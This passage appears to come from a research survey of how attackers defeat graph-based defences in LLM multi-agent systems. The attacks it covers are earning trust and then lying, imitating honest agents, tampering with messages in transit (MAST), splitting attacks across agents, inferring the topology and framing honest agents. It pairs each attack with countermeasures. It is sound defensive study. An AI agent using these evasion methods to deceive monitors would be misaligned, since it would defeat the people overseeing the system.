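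This attacker was also careless, since it lied on every question after the warm-up. Under the update rule, an agent's weight settles near the share of questions its opening answer gets right. An attacker that lies on one question in ten and gets the rest right would end up with a weight near 0.9, above an honest agent that is right 80% of the time. Abedini and colleagues argue that updating without a warm-up avoids the problem because there is no test period to exploit. They did not run that version against an adaptive attacker, and it would not stop one that lies only rarely.

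The experiment did not fully meet the standard for a fair test. The attacker knew when the test took place, but it could not query the defence or optimise its attack. It changed its behaviour once, according to a fixed plan, and that was enough to defeat the frozen weights. Attackers could also gradually game trust in other designs, including DynaTrust and EigenTrust.

A defender can respond by continuing to test agents at random with questions that look like real work, and by giving more weight to errors on important tasks. It also helps to require a separate check for every risky action, so that an attacker with a perfect record cannot get a harmful command through on reputation alone.

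### Imitating honest agents

Trust gaming is one of several options an attacker has. The evidence on whether these options work against defences that score agents or links is uneven.

| Attacker's option | Tested against a graph defence? |
|---|---|
| Earn trust, then lie | Yes, with trust weights |
| Stay close to normal language | Yes, but only with fixed prompts or methods |
| Tamper with messages in transit | Fixed tampering yes, trained tampering no |
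| Split content among several agents | No, only inferred |
| Infer the topology | No, only tested against text filters |
| Provoke false isolation | No, only inferred |

Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini agents and common-sense questions to test whether BlindGuard could detect malicious agents that write more like honest ones. They rewrote the attack prompt so that a malicious agent knew the correct answer and imitated the reasoning behind it while defending the wrong one. They report that BlindGuard still separated malicious agents from honest ones well and kept the attack success rate low. In Wu and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard also caught most of the attackers that copied other agents' text.

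These results are encouraging, because an attacker that argues for a wrong answer can't sound entirely like agents that argue for the right one. But in the BlindGuard test, the defence's own developers wrote the attacker's one new prompt, and the attacker couldn't see the scores and try again. The test shows that BlindGuard does not fail at the first attempt to imitate honest reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how BlindGuard would perform against an attacker that searches through many versions.

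The defender can make imitation harder by checking claims as well as style. Searching for supporting evidence, or attempting the task separately, can reveal a wrong answer even when its language looks normal. This works for questions whose answers an outsider can verify, but less well for judgements or plans.

### Tampering with messages in transit

An attacker may not need to control any agent. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, studies an attacker who controls some of the links and alters honest messages as they pass between agents. Their system, MAST, uses a trained language model to choose an aim that suits the task and pursue it in small steps over several rounds. Each altered message must stay close to the original in meaning and wording.

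MAST achieved its aim in 72% to 95% of cases, across six kinds of task and three communication structures, with groups of about three agents. Another language model inspected every message for signs of tampering. MAST's stealthiness score, which appears to be the share of messages that passed this inspection, was between 68% and 83%. Two versions of an earlier interception attack scored between 12% and 49%. The success rates somewhat overstate MAST's strength, because the attacker picks its own aim and can pick an easy one.

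Two other results bear on how to test defences. First, training raised the attack's success rate on three groups of tasks from 32–36% to 75–90%, so a test with the untrained version would have understated the risk by more than half. Second, blending in barely reduced the attack's success. When Yan and colleagues removed either of the two similarity requirements, the success rate changed by between −2 and +5 percentage points, while the stealthiness score dropped by 11 to 25 points.

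The inspector judged messages one at a time, and nobody seems to have tested MAST against a detector that compares agents. Such a detector might miss the altered messages. The similarity requirement limits the distance between the original and altered messages' vectors to about 40% of the original vector's length (if both have the same length), whereas BlindGuard learns from artificial outliers at a distance of 80%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems may measure similarity with different models.

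Yan and colleagues also did not measure which agent gets the blame. Suppose the attacker controls the link from A3 to A1 in the complete graph of six agents. If the defence records messages as they arrive, the altered text appears under A3's name. Pruning A3's outgoing edges removes the compromised link along with four good ones, and the attacker can move to another link. If the defence records messages as A3 writes them, the record contains no trace of the attack. In a star, tampering with one message from the hub could lead the defence to cut off the hub, which would end the collaboration.

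The method in *SAIGuard* avoids this kind of blame by requesting a new message from the sender, and it stopped a fixed hijacking attack. But the new message may have to cross the same link. The defence also has to establish that the sender is honest, which may not be possible from a message's content alone.

Digital signatures address tampering more directly, because they let A1 check whether someone has altered A3's message. The attacker would then have to steal A3's signing key or corrupt A3 itself. Tampering is therefore one of the few options on the list with a well-understood remedy.

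### Splitting content among agents

An attacker with several compromised agents could give each a harmless-looking part of the attack and let an honest agent combine the parts. A detector that flags agents with a suspicion score above 0.5 would catch one agent that scores 0.8 but miss two that score 0.4 each. No study seems to have tested this kind of attack against a graph defence. MAST provides indirect evidence because it divides an attack's goal into steps, but it spreads them over rounds rather than agents.

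The natural response is to score the network as a whole, and *SAIGuard* does this alongside its checks on single agents. However, the version that processes many messages at once can raise an alarm and then find no message to block. This happens when only the network's score is too high, because either the network's score or an agent's own score can trigger the alarm, but the next step uses only the agents' scores to look for the responsible message. The pilot run behind the method was close to this case, since only the combined state changed much.

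In that situation, a defender could hold back the whole round and ask every agent to write its message again. The parts of a split attack have to come together before they do harm, so the defender could also examine the complete request, and where each part of it came from, at the agent that runs a command or sends a payment. Splitting also requires the attacker to control or infect more agents, so there are more chances to detect the attack.

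### Learning the topology

Knowing the topology helps an attacker choose a target, such as the hub of a star. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the topology is harder to hide than it may seem. The attacker in the paper controls one ordinary agent and infers which agents are connected from the content and style of conversations, without asking for any agent's name. In tests with small open models, the attacker recovered most of the links, including in networks of up to 20 agents.

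The attack depends on some favourable conditions. The attacker knows which agents take part and can study similar conversations in its own network. The agents also had distinct roles, such as checking for stereotypes or judging physical plausibility, which made their writing easier to tell apart. An attacker would learn less from a group of identical agents. The tests used a keyword filter and Llama Guard as defences, neither of which uses the graph.

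Hu and colleagues found that more contact in the film recommender did not always make the topology easier to infer. With three films per turn instead of two, their attacker found more of the real links but also guessed more false ones, and its overall long-run accuracy was lower.

Removing names from messages is therefore weak protection. A defender can also stop agents from passing on conversation history that the recipient does not need, or change the connections from one task to the next so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. But a defence should not depend on keeping the graph secret. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, attackers who knew nothing about the topology still did great damage when they happened to be at the hub. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the graph and to give the hub the strictest checks.

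### Provoking false isolation

If a defence can cut off agents, an attacker can try to make an honest agent look guilty so that the defence cuts it off. No study appears to have tested this against a graph defence, but detectors already flag honest agents that no one has tried to frame, as BlindGuard did with the hub of a star-shaped network.

The way a defence chooses suspects can increase the risk of isolating honest agents. If it always flags as many agents as there are malicious ones, as BlindGuard did in its main tests, it isolates an honest agent for every malicious one it misses. Rules that blame an agent for its neighbours' behaviour, like the one in INFA-Guard, have a similar problem if an attacker can influence those neighbours.

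False isolation can also change the result of a vote. If A5 and A6 are malicious in the complete graph of six agents, the four honest agents outvote them. If isolated agents lose their vote and the attacker gets two honest agents isolated, the vote is tied. With three isolated, the attacker has a majority of two to one without having persuaded or infected anyone.

The best protection against false alarms is to make the first response mild and reversible. Asking for a new message, lowering a trust weight or withholding a dangerous tool does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Cutting off a hub should require evidence that one neighbour could not have produced alone, such as a signed harmful message or a failed test in a separate environment. A defender can also cap the number of agents the system may isolate without human approval. The cap limits the harm an attacker can do through false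 alarms, but if the attacker controls more agents than the cap allows the system to isolate, some will stay connected until a person approves their isolation.
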